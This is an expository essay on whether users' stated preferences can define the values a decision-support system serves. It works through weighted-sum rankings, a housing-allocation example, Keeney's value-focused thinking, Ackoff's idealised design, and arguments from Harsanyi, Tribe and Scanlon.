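# Whether stated user preferences can stand in for the values a decision-support system should serve

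## What a decision-support system needs to know about values

A decision-support system is a computer system that ranks, recommends or explains options for a person who then decides. Examples include a spreadsheet that compares factory sites, a program that orders a housing waiting list and an AI assistant that suggests which job offer to take. The term dates from 1971, when Gorry and Scott Morton, two management scholars, argued that companies should devote more of their computing to managers' decisions. Writers later proposed ten possible defining attributes. Konsynski, Stohr and McGee (1992), in *A Review and Critique of DSS*, judged only two necessary: the system supports decision makers rather than replacing them, and people use it for decisions that are at best partly structured.

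A decision is structured if somebody can write down the whole procedure for making it beforehand, such as a formula for how much stock to reorder. Konsynski and colleagues report one account in which a decision lacks structure to the extent that its objectives are unclear or in conflict, its options are hard to list and its effects are uncertain. People therefore use decision support largely where nobody has settled what would count as a good result. Yet a system needs some standard of better and worse to rank options. Designers often take that standard from what clients or users say they want, and the information-systems researchers Klein and Hirschheim (1996) list this tailoring to the user's preferences among the ideals that guide the field.

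The phrase "clients or users" leaves open whose values the system should serve. The client commissions the system, the user operates it, and affected persons live with its results. Someone asking an assistant which bicycle to buy fills all three roles. When a council installs a program to allocate flats, the council is the client, the letting officers are the users, and the affected persons are the applicants, neighbours and people who never got onto the list. Critical systems heuristics is a set of questions for exposing where a planner has drawn the boundary of a problem, and each question has two forms. i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) lists the question of who the client or beneficiary is and who it ought to be. A chapter on the method, *Critical Systems Heuristics*, includes the question of who represents, and who should represent,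 the interests of people whom a system harms but who had no part in it.

### Wants, preferences, goals, interests and values

A nurse who works night shifts is looking for a flat through a letting website. She ticks "within fifteen minutes of the hospital" and "under £900 a month", which are her stated preferences. But she lingers over flats with balconies, which are above her price limit. She wants a balcony but has not said so. A site that tracked her clicks could infer this, and economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. Her goal is to reach her shifts on time without buying a car. She has an interest in a quiet bedroom, because she sleeps by day and would be worse off living above a bar, even though the form has no box for noise and she has not thought about it. She also thinks it would be wrong to move so far from her father that her sister had to care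 for him alone. That is a value, a standard by which she judges her own wants and goals as well as the results.

A rental site that ranks flats by the boxes a user ticks may well put a cheap flat over a bar at the top of her list. The flat would match what she asked for and let her get to work, but she would sleep badly there. If the site ranked by her clicks instead, it would show her flats with balconies that she cannot afford. The site would be working as designed in both cases.

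The distinctions also explain why some of these things change more easily than others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes preferences as resting on a person's current understanding of the options, and notes that people often think of goals as strategies for pursuing a value. The nurse might drop her fifteen-minute limit if she hears of a night bus, but keep her goal. A new job with day shifts might remove the goal without changing her view of family duty. The same paper proposes a narrower definition of values, as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental, and criticizes the broader definition in Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) as hard to apply. That criticism is fair when it comes to measurement, but the broader definition is needed here because part of the dispute is whether a standard can bind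 people who do not already use it when they choose.

According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a preference can be flawed because it is underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shrunk or shifted to fit limited options). The preferences the nurse ticked are underspecified about noise and misinformed about buses. If she has learned from years in bad flats not to ask for daylight, they are also adaptive.

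### Where value judgements enter

Before anyone states a preference about results, someone has already drawn up the list of options, and an option missing from that list cannot be chosen. The British government's manual for officials, *Multi-criteria analysis* (Department for Communities and Local Government, 2009), cites the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's objection that starting from options is backwards, since options matter only for what they achieve. Konsynski and colleagues report that most researchers would rather give decision makers a tool to use as they see fit than steer the decision. But the list of options influences the decision whatever the designer intends. Courtney, Chae and colleagues (2005) argue that building a decision-support system puts designers in the position of imposing order on the behaviour of others.

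The choice of criteria can matter even more, and it is easier to overlook. McCosh (1996), in *Ethical imperatives in Decision Support Systems design*, looked at 45 investment calculations in eight companies, of the kind a multinational makes when considering whether to move a factory abroad. The calculations covered wages, materials, transport and the cost of moving the machinery. They left out the cost of helping dismissed workers find new jobs and helping the town attract another employer, though the companies usually went on to pay for both. In the one case where McCosh could get figures, adding such costs cut the net present value of the move (its future gains less its costs, in today's money) from about a quarter of the cost of the machinery to zero. One case is thin evidence about the size of the effect, but it shows how omitting a few costs from a model can exclude a town's interests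 without anyone deciding that they don't matter.

The length of time a model covers works in the same way. McCosh gives an invented example in which a machine costs 7,500 and needs replacing in year seven, while sales grow. At a discount rate of 12 per cent, the project loses 1,898 over six years and 1,211 over ten, but gains 558 over twelve. Software with a fixed ten-year format would reject it. For a mine or a forest, the length of time chosen determines whether the calculation includes the people who inherit the land.

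### The additive value function

Most methods for turning several criteria into one ranking use the additive value function. Each option receives a score on each criterion, each criterion receives a weight, and the overall score of an option is the sum of weight times criterion score:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the option's score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1, and the scores are on a fixed scale, usually 0 to 100 or 0 to 1.

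The scores in the formula are only partly factual. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) uses the example of a crisis response centre. Raising its capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points to its score, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The number of calls can be counted, but the curve that converts calls into points is a judgement about how much the extra calls are worth. The guide therefore has experts report how an option performs and other people judge how desirable that performance is.

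A weight in this formula expresses how much the difference between the worst and best options on a criterion matters, not how important the criterion is in general. In the 2009 manual's example, the Jones family is choosing among seven toasters. Fred says he cares most about even toasting, but his daughter Caroline points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts evenly enough, so the criterion hardly separates them. The family gives it 15 points out of 100, half of what it gives to a £12 difference in price. The Government Analysis Function treats weights that people assign from the names of the criteria alone as invalid. Its typical example is safety, which everyone calls very important even when the options barely differ on it. The formula therefore cannot use people's answers to "How much do you care about safety?" as weights.

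The decision to add up scores is itself partly a decision about values. The Joneses' winning toaster, a Tefal with 70 points, had five listed drawbacks, more than any rival, and scored zero on that criterion, but its strengths elsewhere made up for them. That seems fine for toasters, but the manual concedes that such compensation may be unacceptable in some decisions, perhaps where ethical issues are central, and suggests minimum levels below which an option drops out whatever its other merits. The formula also requires that people can score options on one criterion without knowing the scores on the others. That condition fails if a housing official says that fast letting is worth a lot when the flat goes to a family in danger, and little otherwise.

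The Joneses were the client, the users and the people affected, so they only had to agree among themselves. In a housing office, different people fill these roles. Suppose the office must choose between rule A, which lets each empty flat as fast as possible, and rule B, which gives it to the applicant in greatest need. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scores 1.0 on speed and 0.2 on need, and B scores 0.2 on speed and 1.0 on need. The office's managers, who answer for empty flats and lost rent, weight speed at 0.7 and need at 0.3. Rule A then gets 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and rule B gets 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44. The applicants weight speed at 0.3 and need at 0.7, so rule A gets 0.44 and rule B gets 0.76.

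| Whose weights | Speed | Need | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Applicants | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If w is the weight on speed, A's lead over B is 1.6w − 0.8, so the ranking flips at w = 0.5. Both groups agree on every fact about the two rules, but they could both be missing a better option. If somebody thought of a rule C that let flats quickly to anyone above a set level of need, and it scored 0.8 on each criterion, it would get 0.80 under all three sets of weights and beat A and B every time.

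In practice, an organisation decides whose weights to use by appointing people, because the arithmetic does not determine this. Under the Government Analysis Function's procedure, analysts may consult many stakeholders, but they formally elicit preferences only from a subset, the "decision stakeholders". The rest supply context and advice. If the housing office appoints its managers as decision stakeholders, the answer is rule A.

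*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) describes the 35-question survey that Los Angeles uses in setting priorities for scarce housing. Homeless people report their housing history, risks, daily functioning and wellness. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) proposes a method for eliciting preferences about allocation policies from policy-makers, and assumes that they will balance the interests of those they serve. Under this division of labour, applicants supply facts about their need and officials decide how much need counts. There may be good reasons for this, since each applicant has a stake in the outcome, but officials also have a stake, of a different kind.

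The British manual calls the choice of whose preferences count most "ultimately political" and asks analysts to make it openly. It offers a broadly satisfactory aim, that weights should reflect the informed preferences of people as a whole so far as anyone can measure them. That aim depends heavily on the preferences being informed. The manual also warns that the top-ranked option may still do more harm than good, in which case doing nothing would be better. A score of 0.76 for rule A means that A is the consistent choice for somebody who holds the managers' weights, but it doesn't show that anybody should hold them.

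### Evidence or verdict

Stated preferences may therefore be evidence of what a system should serve, or they may settle it. If they are evidence, the housing office can learn something about what waiting is like from the heavy weight applicants put on need, and other evidence, such as medical records or the number of families who break up in temporary rooms, could add to it or outweigh it. Likewise, the letting site might move a quiet flat up the nurse's list although she never mentioned noise. If stated preferences settle the matter, the site would be overstepping by doing this, and the housing office could argue only about whose statements to count.

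Some hold that stated preferences suffice because people know their own lives best, and a designer who second-guesses them merely substitutes his or her own values. Others, including Klein and Hirschheim, hold that wants need ethical justification, meaning reasons that people who do not share the want could also weigh, because a system that serves some interests usually harms others. A third view is that a preference should guide a system only once it has been corrected to reflect what the person would want with full information and sound reasoning. Still others trust procedure, arguing that negotiation, or a debate in which everyone may speak and only the better argument counts, can move people from their initial goals to standards they are prepared to defend to one another.

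## The case for serving what users say they want

The usual reason for building a system around its users' wishes is that people ignore software they dislike. In the decision-support ideal that Klein and Hirschheim describe, a system succeeds if it makes managers and professionals more effective and productive. It can do that only if they accept and use it, so "the emphasis is on tailoring the system design to the user's needs and preferences". To do this, some designers test users' personalities and thinking styles, build the system in small steps, and show users each step. Klein and Hirschheim note that part of the literature treats user acceptance as a worthwhile goal in itself.

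The practical reason is not enough to support that last position. If the only purpose of tailoring is to make managers more effective, a designer should stop tailoring when managers ask for something that makes their work worse, such as a sales report that hides the bad months. Anyone who thinks the managers' wishes should still prevail must argue that people know their own lives best, that designers who do not ask will build in their own values, that overriding people is paternalism, or that no other standard is neutral between people who disagree. The same arguments support preference learning, in which developers train an AI system on people's choices between outputs.

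### Who knows a person's life best

Most people know more about their own lives than a designer does. The economist John Harsanyi made a stronger claim in his 1982 essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. His principle of preference autonomy holds that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". De Vita, who finds the principle disturbing, writes in *Individual preferences and social justice* that it remains immensely influential in welfare economics, the study of how well off different policies leave people.

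Harsanyi defended the principle partly by attacking its rivals. Hedonists measure a person's good by pleasure and pain, but people care about more than their own feelings. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased. G. E. Moore instead counted mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those that come with friendship or enjoying art. Harsanyi replied that people clearly have other purposes too, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they shouldn't. This puts the burden of proof on a designer who claims that a system has made users better off in a way they would never care about, no matter how well they understood it.

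Harsanyi accepted that people may want things that are bad for them, and took this to mean that those wants conflict with their own deeper preferences. He wanted policy to follow the preferences a person would have with full information and careful reasoning. His principle therefore makes a person's preferences the final test of what is good for that person, but it does not give stated preferences the same standing.

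In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) studied how much business students leave out when they list their objectives. Participants first listed every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. They then ticked the relevant items on a master list of about 30 objectives and marked which ticked items matched something they had already written.

| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives already listed | Relevant objectives missed |
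|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of MBA course (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choice of MBA course (executives) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choice of summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The figures are averages per person. When the executives ranked their objectives about a week later, 35 per cent put first an objective they had failed to list. The internship students were still making their choice, and had a week to think and a reminder partway through. They rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for those they had listed.

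If people had ticked extra items just to look thorough, they would probably have rated them low. The internship students did this with an irrelevant objective that the researchers included as a check, rating it 2.9. Bond and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that these gaps led to worse decisions.

The results are evidence against treating a user's first answer as complete, but not against Harsanyi's view, because an objective on the master list counted only if the participant ticked it. Participants still judged for themselves what mattered to them, and they judged better with some help. This suggests that the letting site should ask the nurse about noise and let her decide whether she cares.

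However, even if a housing manager is the best judge of what is good for himself, that gives him no special insight into the lives of the families on his waiting list.

### Values that designers put in without asking

A designer who doesn't ask users what they want still has to choose criteria, and will probably choose those that seem obvious to him or his employer. What seems obvious varies by place. Klein and Hirschheim cite data suggesting that vendors sold the same technology in North America as a way to cut costs and in Denmark as a way to improve working life. A designer who had worked in only one of those markets could easily mistake the selling point used there for the technology's purpose.

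To deal with this problem, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who objected to starting from a list of options, developed a method in which people work out their values first. He named it value-focused thinking in a 1988 article, according to INFORMS, a professional association for operations research. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he gives the example of air pollution standards. Drafters usually compare pollutants in parts per million. If they asked stakeholders, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

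A chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's 1992 book, *Value-Focused Thinking*, describes how a facilitator can identify people's objectives. The facilitator questions people separately so that early speakers do not influence the rest. The facilitator may ask for a wish list, in which people imagine how they would rank the options if there were no constraints, or ask what is wrong with the present situation and what other stakeholders might want. The facilitator then asks why each objective matters. For example, a regulator may first say that she wants to cut carbon monoxide emissions. When asked why, she says that she wants less of the gas in the air, then fewer people breathing it, and finally less illness. Cutting emissions is a means to preventing illness, and she has more ways to prevent illness than to cut emissions.

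This questioning affects how a ranking is calculated. The Journal of Petroleum Technology uses the example of a pipeline, where fewer accidents are a means to fewer deaths and less environmental damage. If an operator said he wanted all three and a system gave each a weight, it would count the deaths and the damage twice, once directly and once as accidents. The system would then misrepresent what he cares about, even though it followed what he said.

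Measures can also contain value judgements that nobody meant to make. An official who wants to minimise loss of life could count either deaths or expected years of life lost. If she counts deaths, saving a ten-year-old is worth the same as saving an eighty-year-old. Counting years makes saving the child worth eleven times as much, because Keeney's figures give the child 66 more years and the older person 6. An engineer might choose one measure because the data are easier to get, and so settle a serious moral question without consulting anyone.

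Keeney makes a good case for asking people what they want, but the designer still influences the result by choosing whom to ask and what to ask about. Bond and colleagues report on Keeney's interviews with twelve executives of Seagate Software. Together the executives named 39 specific objectives, and they agreed as a group that the combined list expressed what the company wanted. Each executive named 36 per cent of the objectives on average. Only one named a specific objective for society, although Keeney had included it among his prompts. A dozen customers or local residents would probably have produced a different list. This argument therefore supports asking a wide range of people, but it does not establish how much their answers should decide.

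### Ackoff's idealised design

Keeney treats a wish list without constraints as one prompt among many. The management theorist Russell Ackoff built a planning method, idealised design, around a similar exercise, in which stakeholders work out what organisation they would have now if they could have any they wanted. *Idealized Design* (Ackoff, 1993) begins by criticising corporate "visions", in which executives describe what they would like their company to be in five or ten years. Ackoff objects that they cannot know what they will want by then and may not have worked out what they want today.

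The participants begin by supposing that their organisation was destroyed last night but everything around it survived. If they work in one department, the rest of the company is still there. They are designing for the present, so they do not need to forecast anything. They can still prepare for things that might happen, as drivers carry a spare tyre without predicting a puncture.

They then design the organisation that they would ideally have right now, subject to three constraints:

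- It must be technologically feasible, which means that it uses only technology that already exists. Telepathy between departments is out, but a company satellite is acceptable.
- It must be able to survive in its present environment, so it has to obey the law and pay its taxes.
- It must be open to improvement, both through its own learning and through changes that its stakeholders make.

Because of the last constraint, Ackoff denied that the result was a utopia, since a perfect system would leave nothing to improve. The parts of the design do not have to be economically feasible. The participants have to show that the organisation could survive if it existed, but not that it could come into existence.

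The designers then prepare a second version, in which they may also change the systems that contain their organisation, such as a parent company or a government, as long as the change would affect how their own organisation performs. Ackoff reports that this version seldom differs much from the constrained one, and infers that most of the obstacles lie within the organisation and its designers. Planning then consists of closing the gap between the existing organisation and the design.

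Ackoff wants to lift limits because, he argues, people impose many of them on themselves and mistake them for facts about the world. A transport planner in Mexico City, he says, once asked him how to choose among six plans. Ackoff replied that all six would make congestion worse, because new capacity attracts more traffic than it absorbs. He suggested reducing demand instead, by moving much of the federal government out of the city or by shortening the long midday break, when many workers travelled home to eat. The planner insisted that neither was possible in Mexico. Soon afterwards a new president, José López Portillo, announced both measures, though in Ackoff's view the government did too little of either. A decision-support system that took its options from the planner would have ranked the six plans and left out the two measures the government then tried.

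Ackoff's main business example is Kodak. The manager of the computing centre at the company's headquarters redesigned it with his subordinates and several internal customers, and the company carried out much of the design. Their unconstrained version called for merging the centre with two larger ones that served other parts of Kodak. This led all three to produce a joint design, which corporate management approved. The telecommunications departments went through the same stages and then joined the computing centre in a single unit. After this unit compared itself with outside suppliers, Kodak entered joint ventures with IBM and Digital. Ackoff says services improved at each stage and the joint ventures also cut costs.

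This is Ackoff's own account of a method he promoted. He gives no figures and no comparison with a company that reorganised differently. A firm could have many reasons to merge three computing centres. He also doesn't mention what happened to the staff, who had as large a stake in the result as anyone, when outside companies became involved.

Who takes part matters a lot in idealised design. In principle all stakeholders do, but Ackoff requires only the manager of the unit, the manager's superior and the manager's immediate subordinates, who may invite customers, suppliers or others. In the early 1970s a group of executives and staff at a major bank used the method to deal with the rising cost of clearing cheques. They agreed on electronic payments, then realised that if all payments went through banks, the banks would have a record of everyone's income and spending. This gave them the idea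 of replacing income tax with a tax on spending, which the payment system that followed could accommodate. Ackoff rightly presents the episode as an example of creativity. But lifting the limits freed the imagination only of the participants, who all worked for the bank, and nobody in his account objects that the bank would then know what its customers buy.

Ackoff expected participants to agree because he thought people disagree less about ideals than about ways of pursuing them. Eight members of one company's executive committee, who often quarrelled, were amazed at how similar their separate designs were. He says all of France's many political parties supported an idealised design for Paris, prepared between 1971 and 1974, though a later government broke an earlier one's commitments to it. He also argues that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the ideal of plenty and differed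 only over who should own the means of production. That example rather weakens his point when applied to decision support, because a system that ranks options is usually ranking ways of pursuing an ideal, and the two countries spent decades in conflict over those even though they agreed on plenty.

Idealised design can therefore make stated preferences better evidence, by removing limits that people had wrongly assumed. It helps less in deciding whether a wish deserves to be served once those limits are gone. Ackoff might reply that taking part is valuable in itself. When a large group designed a national system for scientific communication, little of the design was implemented, and he concluded that the main benefit had come from the process. Klein and Hirschheim describe a similar ideal of participatory design, in which the ultimate value is people's freedom to determine their own destinies.

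### Paternalism and advice

Even a designer who knew better than the user might have no right to overrule her. Over several decades, Western medicine moved away from paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and towards shared decision making. In shared decision making, the doctor contributes clinical knowledge and the patient's values help determine which treatment is best, so two patients with the same cancer may rightly choose different treatments.

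Software could reverse that change without anyone intending it. IBM's Watson for Oncology, trained by oncologists at a New York cancer centre, used a patient's records to produce a list of treatments in green, amber and red, ranked by how long patients survived without disease. Some people with a terminal illness would rather have less time and fewer side effects, but the ranking took no account of this. Critics thought a talk with the doctor afterwards would not be enough, because the patient would be reacting to a list already ordered by other people's priorities. They wanted the ranking to be based on the patient's values from the start.

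In a weighted sum, a patient's stated priorities can change which treatment ranks first. Suppose treatment A scores 1.0 on survival and 0.3 on quality of daily life, while treatment B scores 0.6 and 0.9. For a patient who gives survival a weight of 0.8 and daily life 0.2, A gets 0.86 and B gets 0.66. For one who gives survival 0.4 and daily life 0.6, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.78. A system that ranks by survival alone gives survival a weight of 1 for both patients, perhaps without either of them realising it.

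Defenders of such systems reply that the software only gives advice, while doctor and patient still decide. Advice is not coercion, but by the same reasoning the letting site does not coerce the nurse if it moves a quiet flat up her list, so long as it tells her why and lets her undo the change. The cancer ranking was objectionable because it presented one view of what matters as if it were a medical finding. That is a reason to object to hidden standards, but not to every standard other than the user's own.

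Some opponents of paternalism, such as the economist Robert Sugden, reject even libertarian paternalism, the policy of steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Qizilbash (2020), in *Informed preference consequentialism, contractarianism and libertarian paternalism*, finds the beginnings of this kind of paternalism in the informed-preference views of John Stuart Mill and Harsanyi. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine Harsanyi's argument with the argument against paternalism. If a person's better-informed preferences can overrule her stated ones, somebody has to decide what the better-informed ones are, and that may well be the designer.

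Harsanyi did give free choice a value of its own. He was objecting to a morality so strict that nobody could read a book for pleasure without first asking whether the time would do more good elsewhere. Suppose that two courses of action have outcomes worth W₁ and W₂ to society, that W₁ is the larger, and that V is the value of having a free choice between them. Harsanyi held that the lesser option is still permissible if

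W₂ + V ≥ W₁

If W₁ is 100, W₂ is 95 and V is 10, a person may choose either option. If W₂ is only 60, she may not. Harsanyi was writing about what morality can demand of people, but the same calculation could guide a system that might overrule its user. The system would leave her choice alone unless overruling her gained more than V, the value of her freedom. A stricter opponent of paternalism would refuse to put any finite number on V.

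Even the stricter position covers only interference for a person's own good. If a housing manager wants the fastest possible lettings and the council overrules the manager because families in danger would have to wait longer, the council is protecting the families. The manager may have other grounds for complaint, but can't object that the decision is paternalistic.

### A standard for people who disagree

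The designer of a system with thousands of users cannot expect them to share an idea of the good life. One patient wants to live as long as possible to see a grandchild born, while another has religious reasons for accepting death calmly. Ranking treatments by each patient's own preferences spares the designer from judging between these two lives, as he would have to if he ranked them by Moore's valuable mental states. This is probably the best argument for following what users say, at least where each choice mainly affects the person who makes it. It also gives a public body a reason to follow people's preferences even when its officials are confident that they know better.

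The housing office does not meet that condition, because its managers and its applicants want different rules. To be neutral between them, the office would have to compare how strongly different people want things. Harsanyi suggested judging this by the risks people will take. If someone risked his life to escape a government that had barred him from university, the risk he took is fairly good evidence of how much an education means to him. Ticking a box on a form involves no such risk, so it does not provide this evidence. Yet the risks people take also depend on how well they could bear a loss, so a poor applicant may turn down a gamble that a rich one would accept, even though she wants the flat more. Harsanyi acknowledged that comparisons between people may rest on too little information.

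Counting every preference is not neutral between moral views, because some people believe that certain wants deserve no help at all. Harsanyi partly agreed with them. He thought it absurd that anyone should have the same duty to satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as very reasonable ones, and he excluded malicious preferences altogether. Ackoff defined a legitimate desire as one that can be satisfied without preventing any other desire, one's own or anyone else's, from being satisfied. These limits on malice and interference apply whatever a person wants, so they cannot rest on that person's preferences alone.

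## The case that wants need ethical justification

Harsanyi and Ackoff judged wants by a standard other than the wants themselves when they set limits on malice and interference. Critics of preference-based design think designers should apply such a standard from the start. In their view, a designer who asks people what system they would like learns something about them but still needs a reason to build it.

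### The objection step by step

In outline (a reconstruction from several critics, not the wording of any one of them), the objection runs:

1. If designers ask clients what system they would have without economic, technical or social limits, they get a report of what the clients desire.
2. Lifting the limits changes what clients can ask for. It does not show that anybody should give it to them.
3. A standard can judge a set of desires only if it could count against them.
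4. An "ideal" that consists entirely of those desires could not count against them.
5. Such an ideal therefore cannot show that anybody ought to serve the desires it came from.

Ackoff more or less grants the first premise, since he calls an idealised design an "explicit formulation of what its designers want". He thinks this is an advantage because people who focus on removing what they dislike may end up with something worse, as the United States did when it banned alcohol and got large-scale organised crime. That is a good reason to ask people what they want as well as what they want removed, but it has no bearing on whether they should get what they want.

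The fourth premise is too strong as it stands, because desires can count against each other. A letting manager who designs her ideal office may find that filling every flat within five days would drive out the experienced staff she also wants to keep, and that she has to give something up. Ackoff describes janitors and machine operators who redesign the same workshop separately, compare their designs and find that each group has missed something important. Comparing desires can therefore correct some of them, but not what they all have in common. If everyone in the room would like fewer appeals from tenants, comparing their designs will not reveal the case for appeals. This narrower premise still supports the conclusion wherever the participants share an interest that other people do not.

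Another response is to deny that any standard exists beyond desire. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe examined this position in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1976). Officials in Los Angeles County had installed more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along a boulevard, where a new culvert had left too little soil for live ones. An article in *Science* then suggested that people learn to want rare environments, and that public policy could teach them to want cheap ones instead. If satisfying wants is the only measure of good, teaching people to enjoy plastic trees seems as good as planting real ones, and it might cost less.

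A defender can answer that most people do not want anyone to manipulate their wants, so the policy fails even when judged only by what people want. But this answer works only as long as people have that desire and hold it strongly enough. Tribe argues that analysts who take wants as given are already making a large value judgement. His alternative, recognising rights in natural objects as a way of expressing people's responsibilities, is much more contentious, but a reader can reject it and still accept his criticism.

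### When a limit is somebody else's claim

Some limits are mistakes, like the Mexico City planner's belief that nobody could shorten the midday break, and others are facts about technology. But some exist because a person has a claim on the organisation. A tenant's right to appeal against eviction slows reletting. An applicant's right to keep medical records private restricts the data the housing office can use. Even the budget is partly a limit of this kind, because money spent on allocation software cannot go to fixing tenants' leaking roofs. Managers who set these limits aside when choosing their aims therefore leave out part of ethics.

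Imagining an office without appeals harms nobody and may help, since the managers might realise that they could hold hearings by telephone within a week. It becomes a problem when the imagined office becomes the target, as it does when Ackoff's planners start closing the gap between it and the real one. Suppose the office takes 24 days to relet a flat, including a 14-day appeal period, and its managers' ideal is 5 days. Abolishing appeals would close 14 days of the 19-day gap, while hiring another inspector might close 4. A program that ranked proposals by how much of the gap they closed would put abolishing appeals first, and it would count the tenants' claim only as a delay.

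A story from Ackoff shows how easily this can happen. A Mexican government agency wanted to use a foreign research group, but regulations prohibited it. The agency was about to drop the idea when it discovered that agencies could employ universities and universities could employ foreign consultants, so it hired the group through a local university. Ackoff counts this among the obstacles that turn out to be internal. The regulation may well have been pointless, or it may have protected the jobs of Mexican researchers or kept sensitive data in the country. Ackoff does not discuss why it existed, and an agency could use the same route to get around a rule that mattered a great deal to somebody.

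### Ackoff's replies

Ackoff kept some limits. If tenants have a legal right to appeal, the managers cannot design it away in the constrained version of the exercise. This protects many people's claims, but indirectly, because Ackoff requires the organisation to obey the law only so that it can survive. A claim gets no protection if the law does not recognise it or nobody enforces the law, because ignoring the claim does not threaten the organisation's survival. In the unconstrained version, even the government is open to redesign.

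Ackoff also expects stakeholders to agree. If a feature of a design would affect another unit, that unit must approve it, or the lowest-ranking manager responsible for both units must decide. A small team planning the national system of scientific communication showed successive versions to a broad advisory group, whose members passed them on to other stakeholders. The planners kept revising until new comments added almost nothing. If everyone affected by a design accepted it after learning what it would do to them, the objection would lose most of its force, because everyone's claim would have been heard. But Ackoff's minimum group of a manager, a superior and some subordinates falls far short of including everyone affected. And when letting officers and housing applicants disagree, the decision can't pass to a shared manager, because no manager is above both of them.

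Agreement within a group can also leave the moral question open. Ackoff's bankers were unanimous that they wanted electronic payments. Klein and Hirschheim list five ideals that other researchers found in debates about such systems, three of which conflict over privacy:

- Under the private enterprise ideal, the profits of the firms involved come first and customers' privacy is secondary.
- Under the statist ideal, the government's need for data on citizens always prevails.
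- Under the libertarian ideal, civil liberties come before both profit and the welfare of the state.

A statist would consider the banks' record of everyone's income and spending a success, while a libertarian would consider it a serious fault. The bankers' unanimity does not help decide which view is right.

Ackoff insists that a design stay open to improvement, which fairly answers the charge that he is drawing up utopias. It does not answer the objection that wants need ethical justification, because telling an improvement from a mere change requires a standard. If that standard is whatever the designers want at the time, every change they want will count as an improvement.

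### Two applicants for one flat

Ackoff goes further with his rule that a legitimate desire blocks no other, which makes other people's desires a limit on one's own. The rule is part of his account of development, which he defines as a growing ability and desire to satisfy one's own legitimate needs and desires and those of others. He says Robinson Crusoe is a better model of development than the banker J. Pierpont Morgan, because development depends on what people can do with what they have. Crusoe also has few chances to block other people's desires, since he spends most of the novel alone on an island.

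Suppose two housing applicants, Amina and Brian, both want the only empty flat. Giving it to Amina would prevent Brian's desire from being satisfied, so under the rule her desire is not legitimate. His desire is not legitimate for the same reason. The rule therefore gives the housing office no reason to let the flat to either of them, even though leaving it empty would help nobody.

The rule also gives too much weight to hostile wishes. If Brian drops out but a neighbour wants to keep Amina out of the building because of her religion, letting her in would frustrate the neighbour's wish, so under the rule his prejudice makes her desire for a home illegitimate.

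An obvious repair is to count only legitimate desires as obstacles. A desire would then be legitimate if satisfying it blocked no other *legitimate* desire. Applied to Amina and Brian, this gives two conditions:

- Amina's desire is legitimate if and only if Brian's is not.
- Brian's desire is legitimate if and only if Amina's is not.

There are two consistent solutions, one favouring Amina and one favouring Brian, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. The same happens with Amina and the neighbour.

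| Situation | Ackoff's rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amina and Brian, two flats | Both desires legitimate | Both desires legitimate |
| Amina and Brian, one flat | Neither legitimate | One legitimate, but no way to tell which |
| Amina wants the flat, a neighbour wants her kept out | Neither legitimate | One legitimate, but no way to tell which |

Ackoff would probably reply that the office should build another flat. He distinguishes solving a problem, by finding the best available outcome, from dissolving it, by redesigning the system so that the problem no longer arises. Dissolving a problem is often better where it is possible, but the office still has to give this week's flat to somebody. Building more flats also can't resolve every conflict, such as when two applicants both want to be first on the waiting list. And if legitimacy depends on supply, Amina's desire for a home is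 legitimate only in a town with enough flats, though she needs help most in a town with a shortage.

The office therefore needs a further standard. It could go by medical need or time on the waiting list, or hold a lottery on the ground that the two claims are equal. People can argue for and against each option, but none follows from the fact that Amina and Brian both want the flat.

### Why wanting something is not yet a claim on others

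"The managers want rule A" describes the managers, so concluding from it that the office should adopt rule A requires another premise, such as "The office should do what its managers want." Philosophers usually trace this point to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality moved from "is" to "ought" without explanation.

The missing premise may be true. The arguments from self-knowledge and against paternalism are attempts to defend a premise of this kind, and they work fairly well when a nurse is choosing her own flat. Designers can therefore accept the objection and still consider wants, but someone has to state and defend the premise that makes a want count. This gets harder as more of the consequences fall on other people.

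Klein and Hirschheim use a classification by Immanuel Kant to identify when wants need ethical justification. Rules of skill are for reaching an end that people already have, such as efficient code. Rules of prudence serve ends that informed and reasonable people would not question, and Klein and Hirschheim's example is designing a system that its intended users will accept. Categorical rules apply when the ends are in dispute, for instance when a system can suit the workers on the shop floor or the company's shareholders but not both. On this view, it is prudent to ask users what they want, but their answers do not settle whose interests should prevail.

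Klein and Hirschheim conclude that systems analysts, who like to present themselves as impartial, are more like lawyers, who take a side. They add that this is not necessarily bad, since courts could not do justice without lawyers. But a lawyer faces an opponent and a judge, and a housing office that buys an allocation program will often have nobody in either role.

In *Preference and urgency* (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon observed that nearly every theory of right needs some standard for comparing what an action does for different people, since even someone who simply wants to divide things equally must be able to measure the shares. He called a standard subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He argued that subjective standards give results about the urgency of people's competing claims that conflict sharply with what most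 of us believe.

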